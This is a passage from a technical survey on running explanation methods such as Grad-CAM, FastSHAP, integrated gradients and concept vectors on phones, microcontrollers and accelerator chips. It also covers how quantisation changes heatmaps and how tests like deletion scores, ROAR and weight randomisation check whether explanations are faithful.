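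The training goal also differs from the paper's definition of a patch's importance, which is the sum of the rewards of all masks that keep the patch. Suppose a picture has two patches, and the class probability is 0.9 with both, 0.8 with only the first and 0.1 with only the second. The rewards are 0.45, 0.8 and 0.1, so the importance is 1.25 for the first patch and 0.55 for the second. But the average reward is highest when the explainer always keeps only the first patch. Ignoring the additional training terms, a perfectly trained explainer would therefore give the second patch a score of zero. Its map would show a small set of patches that is enough to predict the class, which is useful but leaves out evidence included in the definition.

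An explainer as large as the classifier would not fit in the example microcontroller's free Flash. A second MobileNetV3-Small without its standard final layers has about 0.93 million parameters, which take up 0.93 MB at one byte each, and only 548 kB is free. Time is less of an obstacle, because the second network would add 0.26 seconds per picture and the device processes one picture a second. A smaller explainer might fit. Pan and colleagues found little difference between two explainer designs and concluded that structure matters less than having enough capacity, but they did not test how small an explainer can be.

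### Errors in the explainer

An amortised explainer is a model that can be wrong, and a wrong heatmap may look as convincing as a correct one. FastSHAP gives exact Shapley values only if the explainer is flexible enough, has enough data, reaches the best possible solution in training and produces contributions that add up correctly. Real training does not guarantee this. By default, FastSHAP also learns from a surrogate, another network trained to imitate the classifier on partly hidden pictures, so the explanation can inherit the surrogate's errors.

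Rare faults are especially hard for an explainer to learn. Suppose a skin classifier relies on a ruler in one in 200 training photographs and on the lesion in the rest. An explainer that always highlights the lesion is right 99.5% of the time, so training does little to correct it. But a developer would want the explanation to reveal the classifier's reliance on the ruler. The explainer also goes out of date when the developer retrains the classifier.

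When there is too little time to finish calculating an explanation directly, a trained estimate can be better. KernelSHAP is accurate with enough samples, but its maps did worse than those of FastSHAP, which is trained to estimate explanations, in the removal test on Imagenette. Two versions of KernelSHAP scored 0.61 and 0.68, compared with 0.51 for FastSHAP, where lower is better.

A device can check a FastSHAP map by adding up its contributions, which should equal the difference between the class probability for the whole picture and for an empty one. The device gets the first probability from its prediction, and the developer can store the second. A large gap between the sum and this difference indicates an unreliable map. Jethani and colleagues describe a correction that spreads the gap equally over all regions and provably brings the estimates closer to the true values. The device has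 to measure the gap before applying this correction, because the correction always removes it.

Wrong shares can still add up to the right total, so covering the most highlighted region and running the classifier again is a more direct check. On the 216 MHz chip, the prediction, an explainer the same size as the classifier and this extra run would take an estimated 0.78 seconds in total. That fits a deadline of one picture a second if capturing the picture is quick.

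*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) similarly trains a second model to imitate a classifier's score and explain it through named concepts and the causal links between them. In its illustration for cardiac arrest, a low likelihood of smoking lowers the cholesterol score and raises the weight score, and both scores affect the risk. The classifier stays unchanged, so its accuracy does not suffer.

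The concepts and links describe the imitation, though, and the classifier may reach the same score in another way. A device could compare the two scores for each picture and withhold the explanation when they differ, but this wouldn't catch cases where the two models reach the same score in different ways. *DiConStruct* reports that its explainer matches the classifier more closely than other concept-based explainers do on one image dataset and one tabular dataset.

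### Explaining selected frames

A device that cannot explain every frame can reduce its workload by explaining only some. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) describes a similar saving for a display. Its ESP32-S3 chip classified a picture every 159 ms but updated the overlay on a small screen only every tenth frame.

If the device explains a fraction $r$ of its frames, the average time per frame is

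$$T_{\text{average}} = T_{\text{prediction}} + r\,T_{\text{explanation}}$$

Occlusion with 196 patches takes about 3.9 seconds on a phone that needs 20 ms per forward pass. Explaining one frame a minute at 30 frames a second would add only 2.2 ms to the average computing time per frame, but about 118 new frames would arrive while the phone computed each explanation. To keep up, the phone would have to save the frame and work on its explanation in the 13 ms left after each later prediction. The explanation would then be ready after about ten seconds, provided the software can pause in the middle of a forward pass.

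Choosing frames at fixed intervals is simple, but it can miss short events. A device could instead explain a frame when the predicted class changes, when the two highest logits are close together, or when a user asks. Concept scores could also trigger an explanation, since they take almost no computation. For example, a high score for "ruler" could trigger a full heatmap.

Explaining only uncertain predictions would leave out confident mistakes and correct predictions made for the wrong reason. The webcam classifier, for example, recognised a cup while its heatmap highlighted the user's neck. Also explaining a random sample of frames reduces this risk. If a fault affects 2% of frames and the device explains 100 random frames, the chance that none of them contains the fault is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

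The energy saved by explaining fewer frames depends on what the chip does while it waits. Zales, Sharma and Srivastava (2026), in *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model*, estimate the energy for one prediction every $T$ seconds as

$$E \approx P_{\text{active}}\,C + P_{\text{wait}}\,(T-C) + b$$

Here $C$ is the computing time, $P_{\text{active}}$ and $P_{\text{wait}}$ are the power while computing and waiting, and $b$ covers effects such as waking up. If an explanation takes $t$ seconds that the device would otherwise spend waiting, and $b$ stays the same, the added energy is $(P_{\text{active}}-P_{\text{wait}})\,t$. Suppose a board draws 500 mW while computing. A 0.1-second explanation adds 20 mJ if the board draws 300 mW while waiting, and 49.5 mJ if it sleeps at 5 mW. Doubling the computing time doubles the energy per prediction only if the chip runs continuously or uses almost no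 power while waiting.

Zales and colleagues measured one network's energy use on an STM32N657 board. When the network ran continuously, it used 8.0 mJ per prediction at 800 MHz and 17.1 mJ at 300 MHz. With pauses between predictions, the energy spent on the additional waiting cancelled 97% of the faster setting's advantage. A developer should therefore measure an explanation's energy use on the schedule the device will follow.

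### Timings on physical devices

A concept layer has run in a self-driving car (described in a later section), but there seem to be no published timings of concept-based explanations on microcontrollers, phones or common embedded boards. The times given here for concept maps on small devices are therefore estimates from operation counts, and measurements of other networks show how rough such estimates can be.

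*Does per-frame early exit pay?* (2026) timed ten speech-enhancement networks on an STM32N6 board and found that a million multiply-adds took between 82 and 137 microseconds, depending on the network's structure. At those rates, ten concept maps would take 23 to 39 microseconds. But when the multiply-adds in one part of a network increased eightfold, the measured time increased only 3.1-fold, so a very small extra layer may take longer than an estimate based on its operation count.

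Operation counts do not show whether a model fits in memory either. Zales and colleagues used them to select 16 motion-tracking models, but only nine fitted on the smallest of their three boards.

Other explanation systems have run on real hardware. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) covers one that predicts temperatures in refrigerated supply chains on a small computer near the sensors. Preparing the data and making a prediction took 283 ms, and the total with the explanation was less than a second, which is fast enough for readings that arrive every 300 seconds. An earlier simulation had put the whole delay from sensor to prediction at only 84 ms. In *A Performance Study of Deep Neural Network Representations of Interpretable ML*, Schauer, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025) converted interpretable models of sensor data into neural networks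 and studied their speed and energy use on edge accelerators. Neither system explains its output through learned concepts.

The closest available timings for a concept score come from language models. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, using the same dot product as a concept vector. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses one to predict whether a model needs an outside tool, such as a search engine, to answer a request. The probe uses activations that the model already computes to process the request. Across six models, it added 0.35 to 0.69 ms to a forward pass of 10 to 100 ms.

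The probe for the largest model had 11 times as many inputs as the one for the smallest but took less than twice as long, so most of the time was probably fixed overhead, such as fetching the activations. An operation count leaves out this overhead. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so these times do not show what a small device would need.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that larger probes for detecting harmful requests, with 12.6 million parameters, ran in under 1 ms beside a model with 8 billion parameters, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 ms. The probes run at the same time as the model, so they add no delay if they finish first. A microcontroller with a single core would have to run the probe and the model in turn, so the probe's time would add to the total.

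*Undercurrent* (2026) tested probes on GPT-2, a small language model, using an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The time the probes added was too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. *Undercurrent* also tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 ms per activation, while the model produced a token, a short piece of text, about every 47 ms. A probe that slow cannot keep up, so the software either queues its work or skips some tokens. With a queue of four, the last probe result arrived about 0.44 seconds after the last token. Similarly, a camera with a slow explanation method must either delay explanations or skip frames.

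Two of these measurements can be combined to estimate the added time for language models on mobile devices. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured 51 to 57 tokens a second for Qwen3-1.7B, or 18 to 20 ms per token. The tool-use probe added 0.38 ms to the same model on other hardware, about 2% of that time. Reading ten concepts from one layer would need only 20,480 multiply-adds, compared with well over a billion to produce a token. That arithmetic is negligible, so the added time would depend on how quickly the phone's software can make the activations available.

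## Accelerator chips and reduced numerical precision

Neural-network accelerators speed up explanation methods, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions. They speed up predictions too, so a method that needs thousands of passes still takes thousands of times as long as a prediction. If an accelerator cut the phone's forward pass from 20 ms to 2 ms, CAM would take about 2 ms and RISE with 4,000 masks would still take 8 seconds. Hardware designers have therefore looked for savings specific to explanations, starting with the memory that a backward pass needs.

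### Storing one bit instead of an activation

*Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) presents an FPGA accelerator that produces both a prediction and a gradient-based saliency map. Unlike training, computing the map does not require gradients for the weights. Passing gradients back through a convolutional or linear layer requires only that layer's weights, so the chip saves memory by not storing the layer's activations.

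The gradient through ReLU depends on the picture, because ReLU passes a gradient back only where its input was positive. The chip can record this with one bit per activation. If the inputs to ReLU are 3, −1, 0.5 and −2, the chip stores 1, 0, 1 and 0. When gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 arrive later, it passes on 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0. A pooling layer that keeps the largest of four values needs two bits to record which one it kept.

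The test network sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes. Ordinary software would store 3.4 megabits of activations for the backward pass, while the FPGA design stores 24.7 kilobits, 137 times less. Nearly all of this, 24,576 bits, comes from two pooling layers. ReLU accounts for only 128 bits because this network uses it once, near the end. Most convolutional networks apply ReLU or a similar function after many convolutions. Adding it to all four convolutional layers here would raise the total to about 123 kilobits, still nearly 30 times less than storing the activations.

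MobileNetV3-Small would benefit less from storing only the sign of each activation. Many of its layers replace ReLU with a smoother function whose gradient depends on the activation's value, and the blocks that rescale channels multiply activations by one another, so the backward pass needs the values themselves. In a similar network with only ReLU and no rescaling, storing one bit for each of the roughly 1.4 million convolutional outputs would take 175 kB, just under the 184 kB that Dehghani and colleagues left for explanations. The gradients could reuse the memory that held the activations, if 8-bit gradients are precise enough.

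The design also reuses the multipliers. The backward pass through a convolutional layer is itself a convolution, with each filter rotated by 180° and the input and output channels swapped, so the chip only has to read the same weights in a different order. Bhat and colleagues simulated the finished circuits at 100 MHz for three FPGA boards:

| Board | Prediction | Prediction and map | Added time | Logic cells in use, before and after |
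|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pynq-Z2 | 43.5 ms | 66.8 ms | 53% | 72%, 99% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 24.6 ms | 40.0 ms | 63% | 67%, 89% |
| ZCU104 | 15.3 ms | 26.4 ms | 72% | 29%, 37% |

Each board needed only one more multiplier block and one more memory block. The extra control logic was a bigger problem because it almost filled the smallest board. Only the largest board would meet a 33 ms deadline, even though the images had about one-fiftieth as many pixels as those in the skin-lesion example.

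The backward pass took 0.53 to 0.72 times as long as the forward pass, whereas the earlier estimates for phones assumed it takes twice as long. If phone software reached the same ratio as this design, a plain gradient map would take 31 to 34 ms instead of 60 ms, close to the video deadline.

The accelerator can also produce two variants of the gradient map, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which discard negative gradients at ReLU. DeconvNet doesn't need the ReLU bits. Guided backpropagation barely depends on the class, so the plain gradient is a better choice for class-specific maps.

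### Grad-CAM without a general backward pass

Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) designed another FPGA accelerator, for Grad-CAM. They derived the gradient formulas and fixed the whole schedule before installation, whereas ordinary software works out the gradient computation while the program runs. For a small version of the image classifier ResNet18, the explanation took more than twice as long as the prediction in software on ordinary processors and graphics cards. On the FPGA, the explanation added less than 1% to the prediction time.

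Much of this saving probably doesn't require an FPGA. ResNet18 normally ends the same way as the example network, so a microcontroller could also read the gradients from the class weights.

### Chips made for explanations

Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *EPU*, went further and manufactured a chip for explanations. It generates 367 heatmaps a second for ResNet-34, or one every 2.7 ms, which leaves most of a video frame's 33 ms for other work. Its computing core skips multiplications by zero, which are common because ReLU sets many activations and gradients to zero. Skipping them raises the core's throughput by up to 9.48 times. A schedule that reuses data on the chip cuts traffic to external memory by 63.7%.

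The chip also discards some gradients and compresses the result, which makes the heatmaps seven times smaller. Unlike skipping multiplications by zero, discarding gradients can change the heatmap, so a developer would have to check that the pruned map is still faithful. The energy used per heatmap depends on the chip's efficiency of 26.55 trillion operations per joule, as well as on how many operations a map takes and how much data moves to and from external memory.

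Perturbation methods could benefit from in-memory computing, which does arithmetic in the same components that store the weights. Nanowerk's *Scientists develop energy-efficient memristive hardware for transparent AI decision-making* (2024) describes a South Korean design made of memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the electrical signals previously applied to them. Voltages represent the inputs, and the memristors' conductances represent the weights. The currents through a row of memristors add up on a shared wire, which gives a weighted sum in one step.

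Kyung Min Kim's team used three kinds of memristor. One switches at random to generate the masks, another runs the network, and a third accumulates the results into a saliency map. On simple test images and handwritten digits, the system used 4.32% of the energy the same task took in software. If that ratio held for RISE with 4,000 masks, one map would still use as much energy as about 173 classifications in software. The design is a proof of concept, and the team still has to build arrays large enough for practical networks.

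### Explanation as matrix arithmetic

Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote three explanation methods as matrix operations so that a TPU, Google's existing processor for neural networks, could run them quickly.

Their first method is model distillation, which explains a network through a simpler model that imitates it. They chose a single convolution with an unknown filter $K$ that should turn the input $X$ into the output $Y$. A Fourier transform $\mathcal F$, which rewrites data as a sum of waves, turns the convolution into a multiplication of matching entries. Division then gives the filter:

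$$X * K = Y \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; K = \mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal F(Y)}{\mathcal F(X)}\right)$$

The Fourier transform of two numbers is their sum and their difference. If $X$ is (3, 1) and $Y$ is (5, 7), the transforms are (4, 2) and (12, −2). Dividing the second transform by the first, element by element, gives (3, −1), and transforming back gives the filter $K$ = (1, 2). To measure the first input's contribution, the method sets that input to zero and applies the same filter. The result is (2, 1), so the first input contributed (5, 7) − (2, 1) = (3, 6). The second contributed (2, 1).

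A Fourier transform of an image is also two matrix products, one for the rows and one for the columns. Each row or column is independent of the others, so many cores can share the work.

The calculation is fast, but applying it to a single input and output reveals little about the network. If a network always output (5, 7), whatever its input, the method would still find the same filter and attribute (3, 6) to the first input, even though changing that input has no effect. A filter that exactly reproduces one example may give quite different outputs from the network on another.

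The other two methods still require their heaviest computation. The rewritten version of Shapley values uses a vector with one entry for every combination of inputs, which is $2^{196}$ entries for a 14 × 14 grid of patches. For integrated gradients, the TPU combines the gradients with matrix operations, but the network still has to run forward and backward to produce them.

Pan and Mishra compared a desktop CPU, a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and a cloud TPU with 128 cores. They explained VGG19, an image classifier, and a ResNet50 that detects malware. These are the times in seconds for ten input-output pairs:

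| Method | Network | CPU | Graphics card | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distillation | VGG19 | 550.7 | 29 | 15.2 |
| Model distillation | ResNet50 | 1,456.1 | 176 | 36.8 |
| Shapley values | VGG19 | 580.2 | 77.1 | 18.3 |
| Shapley values | ResNet50 | 50.1 | 11.6 | 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 443.1 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet50 | 17.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 39 times is the TPU's average over the CPU for model distillation. The TPU was 3.9 times faster than the graphics card. Some other speed-ups in the paper do not match its reported times. For integrated gradients on VGG19, the times imply that the TPU was 98 times faster than the CPU, but the paper gives 25.7.

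The headline energy figure, 69 times more work per joule, is also relative to the CPU, and it excludes the power used by the host computer that controls the TPU. Including the host lowers the figure to 33 times. The TPU's advantage over the graphics card was 31 times without the host and 13.8 times with it.

None of these results comes from an edge device. Even the fastest entry in the table amounts to 80 ms per explanation, on a data-centre processor with 64 GB of memory.

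### Taking more steps where the output changes

Choosing the steps better can also speed up integrated gradients, without new hardware. The standard method spaces its steps evenly between the baseline and the picture. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, noticed that most of the change in class probability happens in a small part of the path. In their example, the probability had already reached 0.83 a quarter of the way from a black image to the picture, and it ended at 0.89, so steps in the remaining three quarters contribute little.

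Their method works in two stages:

1. Divide the path into a few equal intervals, run a forward pass at each boundary, and record how much the class probability changes in each interval.
2. Share out the steps in proportion to the square root of each change, and compute ordinary integrated gradients within each interval.

Suppose the probability changes by 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01 in four intervals. The square roots of these changes are 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so dividing 70 steps in proportion to them gives 45, 10, 10 and 5. Dividing the steps in proportion to the changes themselves would give about 63, 3, 3 and 1. Bhat and Raychowdhury chose the square root because direct proportion left too few steps for the intervals with small changes.

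They tested the method with the image classifier InceptionV3 on an NVIDIA TITAN Xp graphics card. They set a limit on the gap between the sum of the contributions and the actual change in the output. With a limit of 0.02, the new method was 2.6 times as fast as even spacing, and with a limit of 0.005 it was 3.6 times as fast. The first stage took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse, because some intervals again received too few steps.

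The rule can miss changes that cancel out. If one group of pixels raises the probability in an interval while another group lowers it by the same amount, the net change is zero and the rule assigns no steps there. The total stays correct, but the result omits part of each group's contribution. A developer could reduce this risk by giving every interval a minimum number of steps.

On the phone in the earlier estimates, 50 evenly spaced steps take 3 seconds. A speed-up of 2.6 to 3.6 times would cut this to about one second, which is convenient for explaining a single picture on request but far too slow for video.

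### Approximate multipliers

An approximate multiplier leaves out part of the logic of an exact one, so it uses less power but returns slightly wrong products. *ApproXAI* (2025) applies such circuits to explanation methods and reports that they use about half the power of exact hardware. The evidence comes from a cloud TPU and from circuit synthesis, which estimates a chip's power from its design. It includes no measurements on an Edge TPU, Google's small accelerator for devices.

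*ApproXAI* prints correlations between about −0.005 and 0.025 under its example heatmaps. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If the printed values compare approximate heatmaps with exact ones, the two would be practically unrelated, since even the highest correlation would mean that one map accounts for only 0.06% of the variation in the other ($0.025^2$).

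The paper nevertheless concludes that accuracy remains comparable. That may be true of the classifier's answers, but it would not justify using the heatmaps. Near-zero correlations would suggest that the explanation is not preserved, in which case halving the power is not worthwhile.

### How quantisation changes heatmaps

Quantisation is far more common than approximate multipliers, and it also introduces errors into the arithmetic. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16. If the weights of a layer lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a weight of 0.33 becomes about 0.331 at 8 bits and 0.30 at 4 bits. Each error is small, but a network adds up millions of products, so the errors may change a picture's heatmap even if its label stays the same.

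Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured this for five image classifiers. They trained each on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and bicycles from motorbikes, and then quantised its weights without further training. For each picture, they compared the heatmaps of the original and quantised networks. They used Grad-CAM and LIME, a perturbation method that hides parts of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The table shows the average correlation with the original network's heatmap:

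| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Classification accuracy fell only marginally, so it was a poor indicator of these changes. The two networks designed to be small and efficient, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, changed the most. DenseNet161 barely changed, and the researchers recommend it where explanations matter, but its roughly 29 million parameters are far too many for the example microcontroller.

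The researchers also compared the most highlighted 20% of pixels in each pair of maps, dividing the area the two selections shared by the total area they covered. For MobileNetV2 at 8 bits, Grad-CAM scored 0.571, which means that roughly 73% of the highlighted pixels stayed the same. LIME scored 0.168, only slightly above the score of about 0.11 expected from two random selections of 20%.

Quantisation changes the network as well as its heatmaps, so a changed heatmap may still be faithful to the quantised network. The gap between insertion and deletion scores is larger for more faithful maps. For MobileNetV2's Grad-CAM maps, this gap was 0.312 before quantisation, 0.332 at 8 bits and 0.293 at 4 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.243 to 0.309 at 8 bits and 0.291 at 4 bits. By this measure, Grad-CAM maps describe the quantised networks about as well as the originals.

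The low LIME correlations are also less concerning because MobileNetV2's original LIME maps identified important regions poorly. Their gap was only 0.056, compared with 0.153 at 8 bits.

A device should compute its heatmap from the quantised network that makes the prediction, because a heatmap computed on a server from the full-precision original could explain a decision process that the device does not use.

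Rabbi and colleagues then compared the two networks' Grad-CAM maps for pictures that only the original network classified correctly. The maps disagreed, with average correlations between −0.626 and −0.051 at 8 bits. They conclude that the quantised network usually relied on different regions when it made a new mistake.

The maps could also differ because the networks predicted different classes, if each map shows the class that its own network predicted. Suppose the left half of a picture adds 2.0 to the score for "pizza" and the right half adds 1.9 to the score for "steak". A tiny rounding error could change the prediction from "pizza" to "steak". The map would then highlight the right half instead of the left, although the network's use of the picture has hardly changed. Comparing both networks' maps for the same class would distinguish between the two explanations.

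The study quantised only the weights. Microcontroller software often quantises the activations too, which adds another source of error. The study did not use edge hardware. Each task had only two classes, so the results can't show how maps would change in a seven-class skin classifier.

Rabbi and colleagues review earlier studies that also found differences between networks. Rogers and colleagues (2023) compared heatmaps by eye and found that a quantised network's maps marked objects more compactly. Kerkouri and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had adapted to quantisation during training. SqueezeNet's maps remained stable, but EfficientNet-B0's were very sensitive, so training with quantisation does not seem to remove the problem for EfficientNet-B0.

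### More extreme quantisation and language models

Binarised networks restrict weights and activations to two values. *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021), an early study of their saliency maps, found that plain gradient maps looked much the same for binarised and full-precision networks. The maps differed with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages their gradient maps. At a noise level of 50%, the full-precision networks' maps still showed a vague outline of the object, while those of the binarised networks were almost random.

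A likely reason is that quantised layers amplify small disturbances. The best noise level for binarised networks was around 2% to 6%. A developer who quantises a network should therefore retune the explanation method, since the old settings may no longer work.

In language models, quantisation can also change how many neurons contribute strongly to predictions. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantisation increased this number in the smaller models, Phi-2 and Qwen-3B, but reduced it in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Because the direction of the change depends on the model, a developer can't apply one general correction to explanations based on individual neurons.

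### Training a compressed network for clearer maps

Saliency-guided training tries to make the network itself easier to explain, whereas the methods above explain a network after compression. In *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025) combined this training with quantisation to classify endoscopy images, which are taken inside the digestive tract with a small camera.

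In each round of training, the method computes the gradient for every pixel, blacks out the half of the pixels with the smallest gradients, and runs the network on both versions of the picture. It then reduces this loss:

$$L = L_Y\big(f(X),y\big) + \lambda_1\,D\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big) + \lambda_2\,\lVert S\rVert_1$$

$X$ is the original picture, $\tilde X$ is the masked one and $S$ is the gradient map. The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the network if its answer changes when the supposedly unimportant pixels are masked, where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The third favours maps with few highlighted pixels.

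During the same training, the network learns to work with rounded activations. PACT learns an upper limit for each activation and divides the range below it into equal steps. With a limit of 6 and 4 bits, the steps are 0.4 wide, so an activation of 2.5 becomes 2.4 and one of 7 becomes 6. All the extra work happens in training, so the device needs no additional computation for its heatmaps.

The quantised network reached 79.05% accuracy on Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images with eight classes, compared with 77.48% for a network with saliency-guided training alone. The paper also reports 84.37% for both sensitivity and specificity. These two figures are hard to interpret, because average specificity should be about 97% with eight equally common classes and 79% accuracy.

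Lavaei and colleagues describe the resulting heatmaps as robust, but their evidence is only example pictures. Such pictures can show that a map is plausible, but not that it is faithful or that quantisation left it unchanged. A comparison with an otherwise identical network trained without the saliency terms would be more informative. It should include a test other than masking, because the training teaches the network to tolerate masked pixels. The researchers also did not time the network on a device.

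### Updating concept vectors after compression

Rabbi and colleagues tested heatmaps, not concept vectors, but the same shifts in activations can affect both. In the two-activation example from the section on concept vectors, the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and a score above 5 means that the picture has a ragged border. If quantisation halved the second activation, a picture with activations of (4, 6) would give (4, 3) instead. Its score would fall from 7.2 to 4.8, and the device would report that the ragged border is absent.

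The vector still separates the two groups in this case. Pictures with the concept now score at least 4.8 and the others at most 2.4, so moving the boundary to 3.6 fixes the problem. If quantisation changes channels in more complicated ways, the vector's direction may no longer match the concept, in which case only a new vector will help.

Pruning, which removes weights or whole channels from a network, can have a more obvious effect. If a developer removes 100 of the 576 channels before average pooling, a vector with 576 entries no longer fits the network. Deleting the matching entries restores the right length, but any further training after pruning may have shifted some of the removed channels' functions to the remaining ones, and a vector from the old network does not reflect that change.

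The stored product $w_c\cdot v$, which measures how strongly a concept aligns with a class's weights, also needs updating. If the class weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and the vector has length 1, rounding the weights independently typically changes the product by about 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.02 at 4 bits. A product of 1.0 would hardly be affected, but one of 0.01 could change sign at 4 bits, which would change the TCAV score from 1 to 0.

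Fitting the vectors again on the compressed network avoids these problems and takes little work if the developer has kept the example pictures. The 216 MHz microcontroller would need about 31 seconds to run the network on 60 pictures that show the concept and 60 that do not. A workstation could do this faster, but its software would have to reproduce the device's rounding exactly.

A developer who wants to keep the old vectors should at least run held-out concept images through the compressed network and check the accuracy, the boundary and the sign of each $w_c\cdot v$. Concept bottlenecks need a similar check because compression also changes their concept layer. The final diagnosis can stay correct even when a score no longer accurately measures the concept it is named after.

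## Tests of whether explanations are faithful

Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare an explanation against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what mattered to a network would not need an explanation method. Researchers instead check for effects they would expect if the explanation were faithful, such as a fall in the class score when the highlighted regions are removed.

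### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues compute a deletion score by removing pixels in the order that the map ranks them, starting with the most important, and running the network after each step. If $h_i$ is the class probability after step $i$ of $n$, the score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

A low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion score uses the same formula, but the test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

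Suppose a melanoma photograph has four regions, which a map ranks as border, centre, nearby skin and background. Removing them in that order lowers the model's melanoma probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a deletion score of 0.30. With the opposite ranking, the probability might go from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for a score of 0.68. If restoring the regions in the first map's order raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.70.

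*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a picture of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27 and interprets the score as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the network no longer recognises the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the probability starts at 1 and drops straight to 0. In the melanoma example, the score is 0.30 although the probability more than halves after the first region is deleted.

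The score also depends on the network's initial confidence. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of networks that monitor drivers' eyes, therefore includes normalised scores. Normalisation fails if the network gives nearly the same score to the original picture and the altered one. Only 49 pictures had a valid normalised insertion score for all six networks, compared with 500 for the raw scores. With only five people in the comparison, the exact test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, so no difference between two networks could have reached the usual 5% threshold.

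Testing one map in 20 steps takes 21 forward passes, or about 0.4 seconds on the phone in the earlier estimates and 5.5 seconds on the 216 MHz microcontroller. Developers would normally run the test on a workstation, using the quantised network.

### Altered pictures and retraining

The result of a deletion or insertion test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in the missing details of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They use blur for insertion, because revealing an oval region on a plain canvas could raise the score for "balloon".

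Either way, the altered pictures don't look like the training data. If the melanoma probability falls after the border is removed, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange-looking hole. Hooker and colleagues tested this by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

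Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds retraining into the comparison:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy means a better map.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. It used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 least informative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until those 12 inputs were gone.

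On three large image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other computes the variance of the gradients. Averaging the gradients without squaring them did not help.

Duplicate evidence is also a problem for ROAR. If either of two ragged borders is enough for a diagnosis, the new network can learn from whichever one remains. Accuracy then stays high even if the original network relied entirely on the border the map highlighted. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing several shares of the pixels, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone.

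The test also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels, with three training runs for each combination, or 120 runs in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels.

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area, called the mask. If a map outlines a bird and the test fills the outline with one colour, the network can recognise the silhouette. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the masks alone revealed almost as much about the class as the altered pictures did. The paper's alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, which makes the outline harder to detect.

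### Randomising the network

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from output to input, and comparing the new map with the original after each step.

Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

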